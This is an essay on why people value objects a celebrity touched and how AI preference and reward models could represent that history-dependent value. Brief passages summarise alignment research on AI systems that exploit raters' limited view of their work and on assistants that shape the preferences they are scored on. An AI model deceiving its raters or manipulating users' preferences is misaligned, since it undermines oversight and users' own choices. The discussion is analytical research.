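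This answer shows that an admirer could value the dress for its own sake, but not that any admirer does. Researchers could test this by asking admirers about a dress they will never see or own. Somebody who wants only a personal link with Diana has no reason to care if that dress burns. Many people would probably mind, as they mind when a fire destroys a building they never planned to visit. The children who chose Obama's pen and the bidders at the Kennedy sale were choosing things for themselves, so their choices can't show whether they valued the objects for their own sake.

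Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, argues that none of these objects can have final value, whichever of the usual definitions one adopts. For the pen, the argument runs as follows:

1. If the pen has final value, it has it because the pen was useful.
2. The pen was useful only because something else, the end of slavery, was valuable.
3. So any value that the pen has comes from the value of something else, and that is not final value.

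Tucker asks us to imagine that Diana had been a villain. Her dress would then have a different value, so its value must depend on the value of her life. This means that admirers really value the person.

The argument about the dress is the weaker of the two. As the sale of Hitler's Mercedes showed, some buyers pay a great deal for a villain's possessions, so the value seems to depend more on the owner's importance than on the owner's goodness. Even for admired owners, "they really value the person" is only part of the explanation. Love for Diana explains why her admirers want anything connected with her, but not why they would pay more for a dress she wore than for an identical one from the same shop, since buying the worn dress does her no more good. They must also care about the connection between the person and the object.

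Tucker doesn't think the dress is a mere means either. He says it has *sentimental* value, which he roughly defines as the capacity to evoke our feelings. Sentimental value is relative to a person, while final value is supposed to hold for everyone. His dispute with Kagan is therefore mostly about whether the world is better for containing the pen, and a buyer could want the pen itself whichever of them is right. But his definition fits the secret swap badly. A convincing fake evokes the same feelings as Diana's dress, so it would have the same sentimental value, yet most people who had treasured the fake for years would think they had been cheated if they found out.

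### Genuineness, replacement and the one right sweater

The philosopher Carolyn Korsmeyer thinks people respond to genuineness itself. In 2009 people lined up at the Library of Congress to see the original draft of Lincoln's Gettysburg Address, but no line formed when the library displayed a facsimile that looked identical to the naked eye. Korsmeyer attributes this to the thrill of being in the presence of the real thing, and to a sense that touching an old object puts a person in indirect contact with those who touched it before. According to a review of her book *Things* in The Philosophers' Magazine, skeptics see such loyalty to originals as a fetish or a kind of magical thinking, and Korsmeyer aims to vindicate it.

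Windsor, in *There is no aesthetic experience of the genuine*, accepts that people have these experiences but denies that they are enjoying genuineness. Every object is a genuine something, and the facsimile of the Address is a genuine facsimile. Visitors care that Lincoln wrote this sheet, and saying that he "genuinely" wrote it adds nothing. Windsor seems right. "Authentic" doesn't name any one feature that makes objects valuable, so we learn little from a buyer's taste for authentic things until we know which fact about the past matters to him.

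Some of Korsmeyer's examples also have no human source. After a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, people searched for fragments because they wanted to hold something from outer space. Similarly, participants in India valued a moon rock far above its copy but made much less of Kennedy's sweater. People can evidently want an object for its past without wanting anything like a person's essence.

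Someone can value an object for its history and still accept a substitute. Matthes (2013), in *History, Value, and Irreplaceability*, discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who kept the same eraser throughout his academic career and would have hated to lose it, even if he got another of the same shape and dingy color. "I want my eraser, with its history," Cohen wrote. Matthes replies that a unique history can't be what makes a thing irreplaceable, because everything has one. An umbrella does too, yet most people whose umbrella is stolen are content with a new one. For Matthes, an object is irreplaceable in a meaningful sense only if no substitute would be valuable *in the same way*. Some historical objects fail that test because they are valuable for providing a connection with the past that would otherwise be impossible, and a second object may provide the same connection.

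In *Keepsakes*, Windsor gives the example of a family with two prints of an old photograph of a grandfather, made on the same day and kept in the same album ever since. The family would accept either print, but not a new one from the same negative. Similarly, a fan might be equally happy with either of two sweaters that a singer wore on the same tour, but refuse a copy. Once he has bought one and kept it for ten years, he may no longer accept the other in its place, because the one he kept has become part of his own past.

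The fan who will accept only his own sweater wants one particular object, even though he couldn't tell it from a perfect copy. Hilary Putnam's work on meaning in the 1970s helps to explain how this is possible. Putnam imagined a distant planet where the lakes hold a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical makeup. Before anyone knew any chemistry, a person there and a person here could have had exactly the same sensations and images in mind when they thought of "water". Each was still thinking about the liquid on their own planet, because their thoughts had come from that liquid. Philosophers call this *wide content*, meaning that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings and past, as well as on what is in his head. The fan's thought "I want to keep that sweater" is about the sweater he bought and the singer wore, because that sweater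 caused the thought. If a burglar replaces it with a copy, the fan will go on feeling satisfied, but his wish will not have come true.

Wide content can explain how a wish is about one particular sweater, but it doesn't show that any fan has such a wish. A man's thoughts about his umbrella are also about that particular umbrella, yet he will happily take another. So a thought can be about one object even when the thinker would accept a substitute. The question here is whether the fan would mind a substitute, and the dealer's $20 offer tests that better than anything the fan could report about his sensations.

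### Whether the preference survives the truth

Much of the research on contagion suggests an argument for dismissing these preferences as mistakes. People value the singer's sweater because they believe, at least vaguely, that something of her has passed into it. But nothing has, or nothing that matters, so anyone who fully accepted this would lose the preference, just as someone who wants a medicine loses interest on learning that it doesn't work. This is called a debunking argument because it discredits an attitude by pointing to where it came from.

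The best evidence for the first step comes from Stavrova and colleagues, who found that people were put off by a sweater a wicked person had made or worn only if they thought it held a lot of his essence. The argument would clearly succeed against a buyer who wanted to gain an ability from the object. A golfer who buys Curtis's putter to absorb his skill should want his money back once he learns that a putter can't pass on skill.

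The argument that this preference rests on a false belief is much weaker against people who already accept that nothing was transferred to the object and still care. Participants who refused juice that a sterilized cockroach had been in often called their reaction irrational. Over 90% of the adults in Marchak's study thought a celebrity's object was worth more but denied that it would improve anyone's performance. If false belief were the whole cause, these people should have been indifferent.

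A defender of the argument could dispute each of these cases. Marchak's participants denied only that *ability* passes, and might have thought that something else does. They may also have been reporting what the object would sell for, which a person can know without wanting the object. The people who refused the juice may have said it was harmless while still half-believing otherwise, and Nemeroff and Rozin would count that half-belief as a belief.

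Anyone who explains the preference by a belief in contagion also has to show that the belief sustains the preference and did not merely start it. Someone might take up chess because he thinks it will raise his IQ, learn that it won't, and keep playing because he has come to like the game. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen distinguish how people came to value Diana's dress from what they value it for, which allows for a similar change here. A tendency to think in terms of contagion may be why people care about worn clothes at all, but a particular fan may still care only that Diana wore this dress.

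Aversion to a touched object may be easier to debunk than attraction to one. People who expected to feel worse in a murderer's laundered sweater often would not pay to avoid wearing it, as if they considered the feeling a nuisance rather than a reason to act. Buyers at celebrity auctions, however, spend thousands of dollars on their feelings. Nobody seems to have asked these buyers what, if anything, they think the celebrity left in the object, so it is unknown how many would bid less if they were sure the answer was nothing.

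A preference may not deserve to be satisfied even if the person would keep it when fully informed. Tucker points out that people can value things that aren't valuable, and Windsor gives the example of a pathological hoarder, whose attachments may only cause distress. Most keepsakes don't cause such harm, and Windsor thinks that attachments to them often contribute to a good life. That is a judgment about the person's life as a whole, and the object's physical properties have little bearing on it.

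A direct test would start with fans who had agreed to buy a singer's sweater. Researchers would tell some of them that a laboratory had found no trace of her on it, though the record of her wearing it was sound. They would tell others that the laboratory had found nothing unusual but that the dealer had forged the record. Fans who wanted a material residue should withdraw in the first case, and those who wanted history should withdraw only in the second. Fans who believed in a spiritual essence would respond like those who wanted history, so the test would need a third group, persuaded beforehand that no essence passes by touch. If those fans knew the record was sound and still bid as much as before, the debunking argument would fail for them.

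## What a model of human preferences would have to represent

A preference model is a formal or learned function that predicts or ranks what a person wants. Companies train such models on people's choices between chatbot answers, and online services use them to decide what to recommend. A sweater worn by a celebrity is a difficult case for these models because the contact that makes it special may leave no physical trace.

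Suppose a fan would pay $100 for a sweater that a singer wore and $20 for a physically identical one that she didn't. A model that receives only an object's present physical features, such as its wool, color and size, gets the same input for both sweaters. It must therefore give both the same value, v. Least-squares fitting, a standard way to fit a model to numbers, picks the v with the smallest total squared error. If the data contain equal numbers of each sweater, that means minimizing

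(100 − v)² + (20 − v)²

The minimum is at v = 60, the average. The model is then $40 wrong about every sweater, and more data of the same kind will not reduce this error. The value of v also depends on the mix of sweaters. With three ordinary sweaters for each one the singer wore, v would be $40, although the fan's tastes are the same.

These errors matter once a system acts on the model. If a storage robot loses the singer's sweater and replaces it with the other one, the model shows no loss, but the fan is $80 worse off. An agent selling the fan's clothes would accept $65 for the singer's sweater and count a gain of $5, although the fan has lost $35.

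Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information "hidden context", meaning information that affects people's judgments but that the model doesn't receive. They show that least-squares fitting gives the average over the hidden context, as it does here. Chatbot developers, however, usually fit their models to choices between two options, and such a model ranks options by Borda count, the average share of comparisons that each option wins. Suppose one sweater in three is the singer's, and the alternative is a scarf worth $40 to the fan. The sweaters are worth about $47 on average, so least squares ranks the sweater above the scarf. But in two comparisons out of three the sweater is an ordinary one and the fan picks the scarf. A model trained on these choices ranks the scarf first because they don't show how strongly the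 fan prefers the singer's sweater.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the model output a spread of possible values instead of a single number. The spread for the sweater would be wide, so developers could see that something was missing, but not what. They also suggest acting on the low end of the spread, a sensible precaution when choosing something that may be bad. But a system deciding what to throw away would then value the singer's sweater at $20, which would make it seem even more disposable.

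### Adding contact, cleaning and resale

A better model would include the facts that change the fan's price. A simple version is

V = b + w·c·(1 − k·s) + m·r

where V is the most the fan would pay, and:

- b is what an ordinary used sweater is worth to him.
- c is contact: 1 if the celebrity wore the sweater and 0 if not. The weight w is how much contact adds or subtracts.
- s is 1 if someone has sterilized the sweater and 0 if not. The fraction k is how much of the value of contact sterilizing removes.
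- r is 1 if he may resell the sweater as the celebrity's and 0 if he can't. The weight m is what that permission is worth to him.

Suppose b = 20, k = 0.6 and m = 30, with w = 50 for an admired owner and w = −40 for a despised one. These values are all invented.

| Celebrity's worn sweater | Admired owner | Despised owner |
|---|---|---|
| As it is, resale allowed | $100 | $10 |
| Sterilized, resale allowed | $70 | $34 |
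| Not sterilized, resale barred | $70 | −$20 |
| Sterilized, resale barred | $40 | $4 |

An ordinary sweater, with c and r both 0, is still worth $20. The negative price means somebody would have to pay him $20 to take the despised man's sweater.

A single price can't separate w from m. If the fan bids $100 for the singer's sweater and $20 for an ordinary one, all that follows is that w + m = 80. Three quite different fans would make those bids:

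| Fan | w | m | Bid | If sterilized | If resale is barred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants both | 50 | 30 | $100 | $70 | $70 |
| Wants only contact | 80 | 0 | $100 | $52 | $100 |
| Wants only resale value | 0 | 80 | $100 | $100 | $20 |

Barring resale separates m from w. If the bid falls from $100 to $70, m is 30 and w must be 50. If sterilizing the object lowers the bid by $30, k is 30/50, or 0.6. Sterilizing alone would give only the product of w and k, so the same fall would also fit a fan with w = 30 whose contact value disappeared completely.

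Those four prices are just enough to determine the four unknowns, so testing the formula requires a fifth price. The formula predicts that he will bid $40 for a sweater that is both sterilized and barred from resale. If $10 of the drop after sterilizing reflected only other collectors' tastes, he should bid $50 instead, and the model would need another term to make resale value depend on cleaning.

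The formula can also mislead when it fits the data. Suppose a fan bids $200 for an admired owner's sweater and $20 for an ordinary one. The falls that Newman and Bloom found (14.5% after sterilization and 8.9% under a resale ban) then give m of about $18, w of about $162 and k of about 0.18. The $162 includes everything that comes with the celebrity's having worn the sweater, so it is not the price of an essence. Of the four things that a fan may want from a touched object, the formula isolates only the resale value and a removable residue. To split w further, the model would need to represent, for example, whether a sweater is a secret copy and whether the owner or the auction house cleaned it.

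The weight w depends on the person valuing the sweater, so it isn't a property of the sweater itself. The same singer may have a weight of 50 for one person and −40 for another, and a model that pools their answers would estimate a weight of 5, which is wrong for both people.

### Value over histories

A description of an object's present state may not record past events such as contact or sterilization. This is a problem for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to collect as much reward as possible. Developers usually define the reward at each moment by the current state and action, and value a course of events by adding up the rewards. Such a reward is called "Markov", meaning that it does not depend on how the state came about.

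Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that there are tasks no Markov reward can express. In one example, a robot on a grid must keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is, and its state is only its position. Always going north must be one of the best policies, and so must always going east. North and east are then both best moves at every square, so a robot that zigzags between them does as well as one that goes straight. No Markov reward can prevent this, because the robot's position doesn't record which way it was going. If the state included the previous move, a simple reward would work.

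The sweater poses the same problem. If the state lists only physical features, a drawer containing the singer's sweater and a drawer containing a perfect copy are the same state, so a reward based on the state can't favor the original. Developers could stop the robot from swapping the sweaters by penalizing the swap, but the robot would still get no reward for getting the original back after a burglar had swapped it.

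The limit depends on what counts as the state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that the restrictions Abel and colleagues found apply to rewards that are Markov with respect to the same state space. Developers can enlarge the state to include every past event that matters, but it can become very large, which is one reason Abel and colleagues set aside rewards defined over whole histories. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a sweater's past already allow more than a million different pasts. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) recommends more compact tools such as reward machines, which keep a small running memory of relevant events. The variables c and s serve as this memory in the formula, but someone had to decide in advance to track wearing and sterilizing.

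Auction houses handle this with a provenance record, but the record is also only a present object and may be false. A system rewarded for owning a sweater with a certificate gets the same reward whether the certificate is genuine or forged.

### When nobody can see the history

The fan didn't see the singer wear the sweater either, so his bid depends on how likely he thinks it is that she wore it. If p is that probability, he should bid 20 + 80p dollars. A $60 bid could come from this fan if he thinks p is one half, or from someone who is certain she wore it but would pay only $40 extra for that.

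Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyzed the general problem, using the example of people who rate an AI assistant's work without seeing everything it did. They proved that feedback can leave the values of outcomes that look alike undetermined, even if there is unlimited feedback and the system knows exactly what the raters believe. What the feedback does determine is the average of those values, weighted by the raters' beliefs. Suppose a certificate makes the fan 90% sure, so that he bids

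0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = $92

A fan who prefers a genuine sweater to a fake might bid $92 for one with a certificate, but so might a fan who values both at $92. Their bids would also match on other sweaters with equally good certificates. If they trusted a certificate only 50%, the first fan would bid $60 and the second would still bid $92. A model can use this difference to distinguish them only if it also represents how far each fan trusts each certificate.

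Leaving beliefs out can produce a worse mistake. Suppose the developers know which certificates are forged and give the model that information along with the fan's bids. He bid $92 whether the certificate was forged or genuine, because he couldn't tell the difference, so the model would learn that he doesn't care whether the singer wore the sweater. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests that when people simply see less than the system does, developers should train the reward model only on what the people saw. This would prevent the mistake, but the model would then learn how much the fan values certificates, which he wants only as evidence that the singer wore the sweater.

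In *The Pointers Problem*, a 2020 essay, the AI researcher John Wentworth argues that this difficulty affects human values in general. People care about the actual state of the world, not their estimates of it. But the things they care about are variables in their own models of the world, and they mostly infer these variables without ever observing them. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows him pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. If the pictures don't show a genocide in one of those worlds, he won't rank that world lower, and the AI may learn that he minds only the genocides he hears about. Similarly, a system that learned from the fan's contentment would conclude that secret swaps do no harm.

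The pointers problem is to find which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in a person's picture of it. "She wore this sweater" corresponds to a past event, even if no test can now confirm it. Some variables correspond to nothing. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts if there are no ghosts, and a spiritual essence in a sweater may be a similar case.

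Suppose a fan values a sweater because he believes it holds some essence of the celebrity who wore it. A system that treated the essence as worthless because it doesn't exist might let someone replace the sweater, although the fan might still want the original if he stopped believing in the essence. A system that accepted his belief could spend his money on an essence that isn't there. A better model would represent his belief and his preference separately, so that the system could estimate what he would want if the belief changed, and ask him when the answer mattered. Bids alone aren't enough to make that estimate, or to show how much he cares about things his choices never affect, such as a dress in a distant museum.

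### Preference or mistake

The formula assumes that a bid is what the sweater is worth to the bidder, but behavior can't confirm this. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function, which is what he wants, and a planner, which is how he turns his wants into actions, mistakes included. Even if an observer knew what the person would do in every situation, any reward function could be paired with some planner that produces exactly the same behavior.

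If a man always refuses juice that a sterilized cockroach has touched, three different descriptions of him predict every refusal. He may dislike such juice and act on his dislike. He may not mind it, but have a bias that makes him act as if he did. Or he may love it and always do the opposite of what he wants.

The last of these is absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations doesn't exclude it. Reversing both the man's wants and his planner adds only a few words to the original description, so the two descriptions are about equally simple. Some of the simplest descriptions are uninformative, such as one in which he wants nothing and just does what he does. To choose between descriptions, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People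 evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about each other's wants and mistakes.

When a man refuses contaminated juice, we can easily rule out that he loves it, but it is harder to tell whether his refusal is a taste or a bias. The same question arises for the murderer's laundered sweater, which most people disliked but wouldn't pay to avoid. A model trained on the ratings would include the aversion, and one trained on the payments would mostly leave it out. We can't tell from either dataset whether the ratings or the payments are the mistake. Some participants called their own reaction irrational, which is some evidence of bias, but treating their judgment as decisive is another normative assumption. People's judgments of their own values also change with details as trivial as the order of the questions.

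Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a more principled assumption, resource rationality, which is that apparent errors often come from sensible shortcuts people take when their time is limited. A system that assumed this would give more weight to decisions people made after longer thought. Avoiding whatever a cockroach has touched is a good shortcut when germs are invisible, so the system would probably treat refusing sterile juice as a misapplied shortcut. If a collector had thought for months about a singer's sweater and still wanted it, the system would treat that as a real preference. The assumption seems reasonable, but it helps less with someone who has thought just as long about the murderer's sweater and still dislikes it, yet thinks the dislike is silly.

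### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that preferences are the wrong target, however well a model represents them. A preference ranks options but leaves out the reasons for the ranking. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, and a model that leaves these out may fail on new cases. For instance, the formula doesn't cover a sweater the singer designed but never wore, or one she wore while committing a crime.

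Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that people can always weigh their values against each other. The formula adds the dollars a fan expects from resale to the dollars he would pay for contact, as if both were amounts of one thing. But a woman who has kept her late mother's sweater may have no price for it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap, because she prefers neither the money nor the sweater but isn't indifferent between them.

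They conclude that an AI system should follow standards that suit its role and that the people affected could agree on, such as those of a good assistant. This works well for the lost sweater, because a laundry robot should return the customer's own sweater whether it is worth $100 or $20 to him, and it can do that without estimating w.

Some of these points call for a richer model rather than for giving up on preferences. A model can keep separate scores for an object's history, cleanliness and resale value, and combine them only where the person is willing to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose something similar, in which people evaluate the options in several ways, combine the evaluations where they can, and then decide. They accept learned rewards for narrow tasks in which people are willing to make such trade-offs, and bidding at an auction is such a task. To bid well for the fan, an assistant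 has to know what he would pay and whether he would mind if the auction house sterilized the sweater.

The laundry standard also depends on an object's history. The customer's own sweater is the one he handed over, and only its past distinguishes it from a copy. A robot that registered only physical features could not follow the standard or satisfy the fan.

A harder objection is that the system may create the preference it serves. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through their dealings with AI, so a measure of satisfied preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that shapes what they want. A shopping assistant that kept mentioning which stars had worn which jackets might give a customer a taste for worn jackets and then score well for satisfying it. Even asking "would you mind if we sterilized it?" might create an objection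 in the customer. No improvement to the formula solves this, because the weights are changing, and somebody has to decide which influences on them are acceptable.

### Tests on AI systems

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether language models or learned reward models reproduce contagion effects or track an object's provenance when they value it. They could in principle do both. Language models work from text, which can state who wore a sweater, while a model of physical features alone can't represent that fact.

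The nearest test concerns ownership, which also depends on an object's past. In *Who Owns That?*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 108 people in China and 24 configurations of language models to divide 100 points among the claimants in each of 42 disputes. In one set of disputes, somebody made an object out of another person's material. The models' answers were about as similar to people's (0.698 on a scale where 1 is identical) as people's were to each other's (0.700), but the models resembled one another much more (0.829). When the material was gold rather than grass, people gave the maker 43 fewer points, while the models gave only 21 fewer. So these models use an object's history, though not quite as people do. Their much lower disagreement would matter for contagion, where a substantial minority of people doesn't react at all.

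Language models' price estimates also change with things unrelated to past contact. Lee (2026), in *Does the Outfit Change the Price?*, photographed one $2.43 necklace in several settings and asked models to estimate its price. The four models that gave reliable answers priced it 1.9 to 3.3 times higher when the wearer was formally dressed than when it lay on its own. Telling the models to ignore clothing and setting clearly reduced the effect in only one of them. The study used a single necklace and wearer, with about ten sessions per condition. The higher estimates may also have been reasonable, since people in good clothes often wear expensive jewelry. Still, if a model priced a sweater higher when told that a film star had worn it, the cause might be only the glamour of the description. A test for contagion would have to mention the star in every condition and change only whether she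 had touched the sweater.

Other studies suggest that models may respond too little to where a thing came from. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that labels saying whether a person or an AI had written a comment affected how 505 people judged its reasoning more than they affected the judgments of GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that attributing a statement to a person or to a language model changed several models' agreement with it by less than 1%. Ignoring the source is good when judging an argument, but it would be a flaw in a model of a fan's preferences.

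Another problem with testing language models for contagion is that the classic experiments are in their training data. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), the model gpt-oss-120B never went along with a plainly wrong majority until the prompt named the famous conformity experiment, after which it conformed in 83% of trials. A model that turned down the cockroach juice might likewise be repeating the published result. *CogGym* (2026) found that models rarely recognized the studies behind its tasks, and that recognition didn't seem to affect how well they matched people. This may not be a general problem, then, but the cockroach experiment is better known than most.

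Models may also miss the small wording changes that contagion experiments depend on, such as "owned" instead of "wore". *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that people's moral ratings shifted when changing a few words altered the meaning of a scenario, while the ratings of four models, all now old, hardly changed. For example, people approved of trapping rats but disapproved of trapping stray cats, while the models disapproved of both.

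A useful test would therefore use invented celebrities and unfamiliar objects, and would vary contact, sterilization and resale separately, as in the formula. A reward model could be tested on two replies to a customer whose sweater, once worn by a singer, has gone missing at the laundry. One reply offers an identical sweater immediately, and the other offers to keep looking for hers. Developers could then change a single detail, so that the singer had owned the sweater but never worn it, and check whether the model's scores changed in the same way as fans' choices.
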